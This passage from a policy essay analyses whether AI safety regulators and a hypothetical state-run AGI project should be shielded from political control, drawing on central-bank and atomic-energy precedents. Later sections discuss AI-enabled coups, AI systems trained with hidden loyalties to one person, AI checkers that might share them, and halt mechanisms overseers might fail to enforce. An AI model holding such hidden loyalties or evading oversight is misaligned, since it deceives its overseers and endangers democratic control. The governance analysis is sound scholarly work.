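Some waivers are sensible. If officials learn that the test misses most dangers and prevents harm of only 4, they should drop it, because it would not be worth 6 even when judged in advance. If a foreign company has just given away a model with the same abilities, delaying the domestic one may prevent little harm.

One can distinguish these cases from giving in by asking what officials would have said a year earlier if told the release-day facts. They would probably have accepted an exception for the free foreign model, but they would not have accepted one for a competitor about to launch, because some competitor in this industry nearly always is about to launch. A legislature can write the first exception into the law and let the tester decide when it applies.

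The direction of the changes is another clue. A government that is giving in to release-day pressure will only loosen the rules, whereas one that is learning will sometimes find that a model is more dangerous than it expected and tighten them.

The most striking American change so far made policy stricter. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic had already released one of them, Fable 5, to the public, so this was the opposite of a release-day waiver. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which faced similar pressure, both protested that the government's decisions were excessive.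 The government then lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. One episode isn't enough to tell whether it gave in to the companies or corrected its own overreaction.

### Where inflation is a poor guide

Nobody can yet check whether a model is safe the way anyone can check whether prices rose by 2.5 per cent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing the most advanced models. Models soon score close to the maximum on the standard tests, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. An independent agency could therefore lower its standards without outsiders noticing.

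Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's procedures and monitoring its models continuously, instead of certifying single results. This would also make promises easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a company gave testers thirty days with a model even if they disagree about what the tests showed.

People also disagree about what the rule should be. The campaign group ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and concedes that this measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. In the inflation example, the best central banker became less strict as economic shocks grew larger. By the same reasoning, an AI agency needs plenty of room to change its rules,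 but the more room it has, the harder it is to hold it to a promise.

The biggest difference is probably foreign competition. A country can keep its own inflation low whatever its neighbours do, but a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was built. Suppose foreign models would cause half of the 10 in harm even with a domestic test. The test would then prevent only 5, less than its cost of 6, so the government should not make the promise. With these numbers, the test is worthwhile only if foreign models would cause less than 40% of the harm.

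Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a version of this argument in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as rejecting a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". The argument is more persuasive against a moratorium than against a month-long test. A domestic regulator can also regulate some foreign models. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to offer these models to American customers without a certificate, though he accepts that determined individuals would still get access. Such a rule would not affect how people in other countries use the models.

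### A promise to another state

Foreign competition might also give a government a new reason to insulate its testers: to convince other states that it will keep a testing agreement. Suppose two states would each gain 4 if both tested their models, but a state that tested while the other cheated would lose 6. A state should then agree to test only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to keep its word. If moving the other state's testing to an independent agency raised that likelihood from 50% to 70%, the agreement would become worthwhile. Foreign lenders have valued independent central banks for much the same reason.

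For this to work, the other state must be able to see that political leaders do not control the agency. That is difficult to show in the United States while the President can dismiss almost any regulator. The other state would also want to know what was happening inside American laboratories, which would require inspection even if the agency were independent. The agency would need authority over the government's own AI projects as well as companies.

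Nguyen and colleagues expect even allied governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards, so they propose reserving seats for representatives of allied governments.

Gadinis gives a more encouraging precedent from accounting. The London body that writes international accounting standards was a club of professionals until 2001, when its board members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over board appointments, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the body's standards. But a government that adopts common accounting rules makes its companies more attractive to investors, so it has little reason to cheat. A state that hopes for a military lead in AI has much more reason to. Insulation could still help with such a state,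 but mainly as an addition to inspections that both sides already trust.

### The American record

Political uncertainty has more direct evidence. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. An executive order is a presidential instruction that a later President can cancel without Congress. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal this one, so its supporters knew in advance that a rival planned to reverse it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

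The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. He did not need to change any law to make these changes.

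A year later the same administration partly reversed course. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order in the Senate as a good balance between innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*. Although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal that same month and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The Lawfare article called the result a licensing system in practice.

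The administration cancelled its predecessor's reporting rule on its first day, but less than seventeen months later it was blocking models. The models had changed in the meantime. PYMNTS reports that the administration adjusted its policy after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and that Bessent warned financial executives about the risks of such systems. The policy change looks more like learning than a fixed disagreement between the parties, which weakens the case for treating the 2025 reversal as typical.

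### Why nobody insulated the institute

The institute's supporters had about fourteen months between its creation and Trump's inauguration. If they feared him, the theory predicts they would have insulated the institute before leaving office, as Chile's military regime did with its central bank.

But the Democrats, unlike Chile's regime, could not pass a law on their own, because Republicans had controlled the House of Representatives since January 2023, before the institute existed. During 2024, committees in both chambers approved bipartisan bills that would have given the institute a basis in law, but neither bill was enacted. Biden could protect the institute only by executive order, which his successor could cancel.

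Even those bills would not have prevented most of what followed. A statute would have made it harder to abolish the institute, but the institute would have stayed in the Commerce Department under a secretary whom the President chooses, so Lutnick could still have changed its priorities.

Supporters also had reasons not to ask for more. The institute relied on companies' cooperation, and nobody yet knew which of its tests deserved protection. Suppose an insulated institute with immature tests was worth 0.4 a year to them, while an uninsulated one was worth 1 when they governed and 0 when their rivals did. They would then have done better without insulation if they expected to govern more than 40% of the time. The lack of insulation is weak evidence about their fears, because even fearful supporters would have had difficulty insulating the institute and might have gained little by it.

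### How far apart the parties are

American voters of both parties are worried about AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In an earlier Pew poll cited by PYMNTS, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. According to a figure Thomas cites, 80% of adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

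These polls suggest that neither party would win many votes by promising to abolish safety tests. But they do not show what people think of an independent agency. Terry Moe also thought that organised groups matter more than voters when politicians design agencies, and AI companies are well organised.

In September 2026, the clearest disagreement among politicians was within the Republican party. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models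 (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Roll Call lists other bills with a sponsor from each party. One, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns.

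All three bills would give the work to departments that the President controls. Gadinis makes a similar complaint about Thune's plan and about Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency exists. These would be strange choices if the sponsors mainly feared a hostile President. Perhaps they think no federal agency can be independent after *Slaughter*, or perhaps they care more about getting any rules at all.

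Some of the bills would restrain a different set of rivals, the state legislatures. The Obernolte and Trahan proposal would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and the Senate draft would also override state laws. These clauses would protect developers from legislatures such as California's, which already regulate them, but they would not protect safety rules from a future President. Three years is also a short time in which to entrench a policy.

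### Two designs for a regulator

Outside Congress, ControlAI has proposed more insulation. Its plan would move the institute out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent agency under a panel of commissioners with staggered terms. The President would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The agency could collect fees from the companies it regulates. It would license models before training begins and enforce bans on certain kinds of AI, including systems that surpass people at general tasks or that improve other AI systems.

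The party balance and the written bans suggest that ControlAI wants to protect a policy from later politicians. Licensing the training also reduces the temptation to relax the rules later, because the agency decides before the developer has spent most of its money, just as a ban on building in a flood plain applies before anyone has built there. However, the President could now dismiss the commissioners at will. ControlAI also accepts that Congress might leave the institute where it is, so ControlAI seems to care more about the power to license than about independence.

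The main alternative is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI version in July 2026. Days later it emerged that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the proposed body would answer to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency that the law expressly allows to hand powers to such bodies and supervise them.

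The plan followed complaints from technology companies that the government's moves to slow releases were ad hoc. PYMNTS reports that it was also meant to please Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. The complaints suggest a commitment problem opposite to the one in the release-day example, because developers wanted the government to promise not to block a finished model without warning.

This resembles the case of the power station. Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and will bring in 130 if the developer releases it on time, but only 50 after a long government hold. The expected profit is 30 − 80h, where h is the chance of a hold, so a developer will not build the model if h is above 37.5%. A board partly chosen by industry is a reasonable way to reassure such developers because it will be less eager than the government to stop a release, but that also makes it a poor way to convince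 the public or another state that testing will be strict.

Thomas's version of the industry body would also guard against political rivals. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A majority would come from outside the industry. Thomas openly presents this as protection against "partisan whiplash".

| | ControlAI's agency | Thomas's industry body |
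|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The President and the Senate, with limits on party membership | The board, subject to a veto by the supervising agency |
| Who can dismiss them | The President | Only the board |
| Who pays | The companies it regulates | Computing providers, who pass the charge on to customers |
| Main power | Licences before training and use | Tests before deployment, under rules that the supervising agency approves |
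| Whom it would reassure | People who fear weak enforcement | Developers who fear arbitrary or changing enforcement |
| Motive it suggests | Mostly fear of later politicians | Commitment to developers, and fear of swings between Presidents |

The industry body would not by itself stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again, which weakens it as a commitment to developers. Congress would also have to limit that power.

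The private body's independence might not last either. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recalls that an early SEC chairman wanted stock exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, and the SEC gradually took over more of the decisions. If authority over AI shifted in the same way, it would move to officials whom the President can dismiss. Congress cannot easily prevent this by giving the private body more power, because courts demand more public control over such a body as its coercive power grows.

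Frazier prefers several smaller private bodies, each working under an agency that knows the field, such as cybersecurity or biology. The government would keep the power to suspend or forbid a release, or would at least have to review such decisions before they took effect. This arrangement is easier to defend in court, but it would return the decision to politicians when release-day pressure is strongest.

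Nguyen and colleagues worry more about funding. They compare an industry-funded tester with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose securities they rated. They want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and companies to guarantee testers access for several years so that no company can quietly withdraw it. Those changes would make the body more reassuring to the public and possibly less reassuring to developers.

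### From a regulator to an accord

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a new body, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Conservatives were not united behind the plan. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supported it, but acknowledged that the Examiner had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Even if the order had been issued, a later President could have cancelled it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

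On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord instead. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The text allows for turning these steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

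In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States will stick with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

If the accord binds anyone, it binds the companies. The President gave up no powers and can still block a model, or choose not to, for any reason the law allows, so developers got little of the predictability they had asked for in the summer. The usual theory of delegation predicts that a President will keep every power and rely on cooperative companies, so neither explanation of insulation is needed here.

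### The British institute

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under a Conservative government. It is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so ministers could redirect or close it as easily as Lutnick redirected the American one. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024, and it still tests models before release. Gadinis reports that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ahead of launch, found a way around all of the model's safeguards, and published the result.

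The institute survived a change of government because the new government wanted it, which suggests that how much the parties disagree can matter more than an agency's legal form. But the contrast with the United States is smaller than it looks. Labour renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to serious security risks, four months before Lutnick made similar changes to the American institute. Neither institute could block a model's release, so neither government had to decide whether to overrule its institute for a company in a hurry to release one.

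### Which explanation fits better

Political uncertainty fits proposals to insulate AI safety restraints in the United States better than credible commitment does. A rival promised to cancel the 2023 order and did so, while nobody has documented a government waiving a compulsory test on release day, and no such federal test has existed. The next President matters more as a rival than the other party does, since members of both parties support some restraints. The exception is Bessent's plan, which credible commitment explains better, but the promise there was to treat developers predictably, which a government could do with lax rules as well as strict ones.

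Records from the June 2026 framework could change this judgement. If they showed that officials regularly cut tests short for companies in a hurry, and that developers spent less on preparation as a result, there would be real evidence of the release-day problem. Fear of rivals would also not easily explain a President with a secure majority giving up the power to waive tests, as Gordon Brown gave up control of interest rates, or an agreement in which another state insisted that an independent American agency do the testing. If a Democrat took office in 2029 and left the testing arrangements largely unchanged, supporters of safety rules would have less reason to fear the next change of President.

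## Which explanation fits insulating a state-run AGI project

A central bank controls a policy, but a state-run AGI project would also control a capability that could help decide who governs, for example by planning election campaigns, watching opponents or commanding weapons. Politicians' choice about whether to insulate the project would therefore affect their own chances of staying in power.

The United States has no state-run AGI project. Its Genesis Mission, which the government compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project, is a scientific platform in government laboratories, according to the Hamiltonian Journal. But more state control of AI is no longer a fringe idea. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize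 the AI Companies* went further that October, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argued that every technological revolution brings such calls. With no project to study, the evidence consists of simple models, written proposals and a nuclear precedent.

### When the agency helps decide who governs

Under the earlier rule, an evenly matched party should insulate an agency that would be worth q = 0.7 to it when insulated, because keeping control is worth only p = 0.5, the party's chance of governing.

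Suppose that controlling AGI raises the government's chance of keeping office from 0.5 to 0.9. Keeping control is then worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 from an insulated project, so the government no longer has reason to insulate. But losing office could be much worse than losing a policy, because the rival would inherit AGI and could use it to stay in power. If the government values that outcome at −5, keeping control is worth only 0.9 − (0.1 × 5) = 0.4, and insulation is again the better choice.

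All these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to most of them:

- AGI might not help governments win elections that much. It could make them unpopular by putting people out of work, or the opposition might have good AI of its own. If it raised the chance of keeping office only to 0.6, insulation would be worthwhile even without any fear of a rival who holds AGI.
- The cost of losing has to be above 2 to change the government's mind. If AGI raised its chance of keeping office to 0.99, the cost would have to be above 29. Fear of losing is therefore least useful as a restraint when AGI is best at keeping its owner in office.
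- The insulation has to last. A government that gives up control also gives up its electoral advantage, so its rival takes office half the time. With a cost of 5, insulation stops being worthwhile if a rival in office has more than about a 10% chance of seizing the project.
- A governing party may not share its leader's interests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a leader who had taken power with AI could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems. Members of the President's own party might therefore value keeping control at less than 0.9.

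### Agreeing before anyone has it

The calculation changes if two evenly matched parties consider whether to insulate the project before either knows who will be in office when AGI arrives. Without insulation, each expects an even chance of being in power or being shut out.

| Cost of losing to a rival who holds AGI | Keeping control, for a government that already has AGI | No insulation, for a party that doesn't know who will have it | Insulated project |
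|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.7 |

With a cost of 0 or 1, both parties would agree to insulate the project before either had AGI, but whichever got it would refuse afterwards. With a cost of 5, both would still agree afterwards, but the party with AGI would gain only 0.3 from insulation, compared with 2.7 for each party beforehand. At that earlier stage, each party would be better off with insulation even if a rival in office had a 90% chance of seizing the project.

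Forethought makes the same argument in words: before people know who will be able to seize power, even powerful leaders have reason to support protections against it. Its weakness is that somebody is always in office already. If the penalty for losing is 1, a government refuses to insulate once it is more than about 94% sure that it will be the one to hold AGI. If there is no extra penalty for losing, the threshold is 75%. A President could easily be that sure if they expected AGI within two years, but not if they expected it in ten.

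Chile's military regime could wait until it expected defeat before making the central bank independent. A government that controls AGI may never expect defeat, so waiting until it does is a poor plan for anyone who wants the project insulated.

### Promises that become harder to keep

A government could also want insulation because it needs others to trust it. It might promise not to use AGI against its domestic opponents, its allies or the companies whose computing power it had taken over. All three promises pass the first check for self-binding, since breaking them becomes more tempting once AGI works. They pass the second because these groups must make decisions before then.

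Opponents must decide whether to vote for the project's funding and founding law. A neutral board would probably not convince them if the President chose its members. They would have more reason to trust what their own people could see. Forethought recommends telling legislators from all major parties what the systems can do and how the project uses them. It also recommends sharing AI that is good at political strategy with every party, so that no government could campaign with AI advice its opponents lacked.

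Allies must decide whether to supply chips and researchers to the project or start their own. They have been disappointed before. Britain and Canada helped to develop the atomic bomb, and wartime agreements promised continued cooperation, but in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear information. The law's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Winston Churchill that he would not have proposed it if the Senate had seen the 1943 agreement. Congress acted without knowing about a promise that a President had made in secret, rather than giving in to a temptation to break it. Allies should therefore want any promise about the AGI project to be in a treaty or a statute.

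They could also ask for physical control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the systems or whether to release them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

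The switches and the split weights are safeguards in case the United States takes over the data centres after creating AGI. They address the right problem, but they might not work. Soldiers who control a building can disconnect a switch inside it, and somebody has to decrypt the weights before the system can run. The proposal calls for encryption only if it is technically feasible, and describes many of its details as probably wrong.

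Companies must decide whether to keep building data centres that the government may take over. If a data centre costs 100, would earn 130, and brings only 80 in compensation if the government takes it, the company's expected profit is 30 − 50t, where t is the chance of a takeover. It won't build if t is above 60%. With compensation of 100 or more, it can't lose money. The company therefore needs a compensation formula and a court that will enforce it more than it needs an independent project. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress promised owners of nuclear material "just compensation" when it transferred their property to the government. A company would also want a date for the return of its computers and the right to sell access to the systems that the project trained on them.

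AGI differs most from monetary policy on the fourth check, whether the government would lose more than it gained by overriding the insulated body. A Chancellor who overrode the Bank of England would still need voters, lenders and civil servants afterwards. Forethought observed in a 2025 report that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace all of them. The penalty for breaking a promise might therefore shrink just as the temptation to break it grew. A government that wanted to be believed would need to make misuse difficult in advance, because others could not rely on it being punished later.

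### What the proposals would insulate

The most detailed American design comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. It has seven features:

1. Information escalation: technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the project increases its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
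2. Pause protocols: any member of staff can trigger a short halt to training, and longer halts need more senior approval.
3. Board oversight: technical experts approve or block large training runs and new uses of models inside the project.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks whether the project manages its risks properly, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division: it follows foreign projects and plans for crises, including a power grab from inside.
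6. A verification project: it develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI.
7. An automated research plan: it limits how much research AI systems may do without the board's approval.

Congress would create a board modeled on two nuclear safety bodies whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The board would need a supermajority to let the project train or use a more powerful model. The President could order a halt alone but could not restart training without the board. Hastings-Woodhouse expects fear of foreign competitors to tempt the project into accepting too much risk, so this part of the design fits credible commitment. The temptation resembles the release-day problem in AI regulation, except that the pressure comes from a foreign rival instead of an impatient customer.

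The board would have no say over how the government used AGI for strategic purposes, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the general danger of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. But an AGI that reliably obeyed the President could pass every technical safety test and still help the President rig an election. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that existing checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power, and calls for oversight that prevents misuse without slowing the project too much.

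Forethought's 2025 report starts from that danger. In one scenario, a head of state centralises AI development for national security reasons, uses exclusive access to the AI to win landslides and prosecute opponents, and eventually dissolves the legislature. The report's main advice is to avoid a single project unless other risks make one necessary. If a government does create one, Forethought prefers a partnership with companies to nationalisation, with oversight by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries. Forethought also wants formal rules against using AI for a party's or an individual's political gain, and wants authority divided among the project's senior officials.

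No government has adopted any of these designs, so they are evidence of what researchers fear and only indirect evidence of what politicians would do. On the models above, political uncertainty better explains a domestic law to insulate an AGI project. In Terry Moe's account, an agency's founders worried that a rival would reverse their policy, but here both parties would have the larger fear that a rival might never leave office. Credible commitment better explains the controls that allies would hold, since the United States would accept them in return for chips, talent and money. Under either explanation, a President who already had AGI and felt safe would have little reason to give it up.

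### The Atomic Energy Commission

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme from the Army on 1 January 1947. In the fight over its creation, often remembered as one between soldiers and civilians, the Army's side wanted insulation too. In 1945, War Department lawyers drafted a plan for experts to run atomic energy with little political interference. The commissioners would have served indefinitely, and the President would have had limited power to dismiss them.

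The Army supported the resulting May-Johnson bill, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected. A history from the Y-12 nuclear site at Oak Ridge explains that they disliked military control and wanted to exchange scientific information freely again. Truman dropped the bill. In his February 1946 *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians" and a government monopoly on the material for bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, objected to civilian custody of the weapons in a debate that Atomic Archive describes as sometimes bitter, but Congress passed McMahon's bill that summer.

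The law created a commission whose five members had staggered five-year terms and the same protection from dismissal that FTC members had until *Slaughter*. Congress insulated the laboratories and factories from the Army but left the most dangerous decisions with an elected politician, the President. The commission could make weapons only with the President's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year, and the President could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. The President also chose the general manager and settled the commission's disputes with the military.

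Party rivalry soon affected the commissioners' terms. The first terms all ended on 1 August 1948, which gave the President and Congress a chance to review the commissioners' work (Truman Library, 1948). Truman wanted full terms for all five, including five years for the chairman, David Lilienthal. Republicans controlled Congress and expected to win the presidency that November, and TIME reported that they did not want such an important appointment to run through the next administration. A joint committee of Congress voted 11 to 5 for a two-year extension (United Press, *Congress Unit Approves 2-Year Atomic Terms*). Truman signed it reluctantly, complaining that it gave the programme "an aura of uncertainty and of partisan politics" (Truman Library, 1948).

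This is unusually direct evidence for political uncertainty, because it records why a party that expected to win opposed long terms. It is less clear that Truman wanted to entrench friends, since the law already prescribed those terms and the stated reason was continuity. Truman went on to win the election.

Long terms kept some of Truman's appointees in place under the next President, Dwight Eisenhower, but these appointees had less influence than their votes should have given them. TIME reported that the three remaining Truman commissioners warned against concentrating authority in Eisenhower's chairman, Lewis Strauss. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, complained that Strauss had shut colleagues out of some matters. Another asked for equal access to information.

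The Atomic Energy Commission lasted 28 years. It promoted nuclear energy and regulated it, and by the 1960s critics were calling its safety rules too weak. Congress abolished it, and two agencies took over its work in January 1975. Licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members had the same protection from dismissal as the old commission's (text on LegalFix). They had staggered terms, and no more than three of the five could belong to one party (version on GovInfo). Research and weapons production went to an agency under a single administrator without that protection.

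The precedent is a seriously limited guide to AGI because having the world's only atomic bombs did little to help Truman win votes in 1948, so nobody had to insulate the commission to keep elections fair. It shows how politicians share control of a dangerous technology, but not whether they would give up one that could keep them in office.

### Insulating the overseers but not the operators

The main objection to insulating an AGI project is that the project would become an unaccountable power. If nobody can dismiss the people who run AGI, they may be more dangerous than the politicians they replaced. Forethought lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. In the example with a cost of 5, insulation is no longer worthwhile if the chance that the operators will take power for themselves is above about 5%.

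A common reply is to insulate the overseers and leave the operators under political control. The President could still dismiss the people who train and run the systems, but not the people who inspect the systems and can order a halt. Congress did roughly this with civilian nuclear power in 1975. This arrangement is attractive because the power to stop a project is of little use for taking over a country. Overseers who abused it could cause an expensive delay, and perhaps let a foreign project get ahead, but they could not use AGI themselves.

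The nuclear record is less encouraging for weapons, which are the closer comparison to a state-run AGI project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not take over safety at the weapons factories, and Congress did not give them an outside overseer until 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Politicians were evidently more willing to accept a strong overseer for power stations than for weapons factories.

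Overseers also need information that the operators don't control. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appointed the safety group that the board relied on for warnings. The board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Caputo recommended protecting safety staff from dismissal, letting the board approve their appointment, and paying them from a separate fund. Smyth's complaint about Strauss suggests that even these protections may not be enough, since Smyth had a protected seat and still could not find out what was going on.

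With AGI, inspectors might have full access and still not understand what they saw. Someone could train AI systems to have secret loyalties, so that they serve one person while appearing to obey the law. Forethought argues that a single project far ahead of everyone else would be the only one able to look for such loyalties, and that the AI systems doing the checking might have them too. Overseers could use a comparably powerful system of their own, but that would make them operators as well, and somebody would have to oversee them. Several competing projects that check one another would avoid this problem, which is a good argument against having a single project.

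Overseers also need someone to carry out their halt orders. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the data centre has no outside connection, so nobody can shut it down remotely. Senior members of the project's staff would take turns being responsible for carrying out halts. That is sensible for accidents, because the person on duty would also want to prevent one. It is much less reliable if the project's leaders are the problem. If overseers noticed 80% of political misuse and their halt orders worked half the time, they would stop 40% of it. In the earlier example, the government's chance of keeping office would fall from 0.9 to 0.74, still well above 0.5. The overseers could stop more misuse by posting their own staff at the data centre to carry out halts.

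In the United States, a board that can block training runs probably exercises executive power, so after *Slaughter* the President could dismiss its members at will. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote before that ruling. A quorum rule that halted training while seats were empty would still give some protection, but only against a President who obeyed the law.

Congress can create overseers that answer to it. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes a select committee on AGI. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a strong precedent. It supervised the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote nuclear laws and saw secrets that most legislators did not. A committee like that can inspect a project and refuse to pay for it, but it cannot stop a training run overnight. Its control over funding would also weaken if AGI began to earn the government large revenues.

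Separating overseers from operators is therefore only a partial reply. It removes the danger of an AGI project that is accountable to nobody, but it does not by itself stop a President who controls the operators. The separation works best while outsiders can still understand the systems and the project still needs people who can refuse orders.

The choice of overseers also depends on why they are needed. A panel of experts nominated by the President might be enough to prevent reckless training. But it would do little to reassure an ally that wanted its own engineers in the building, or an opposition party that feared for the next election and would want to choose some of the inspectors itself.
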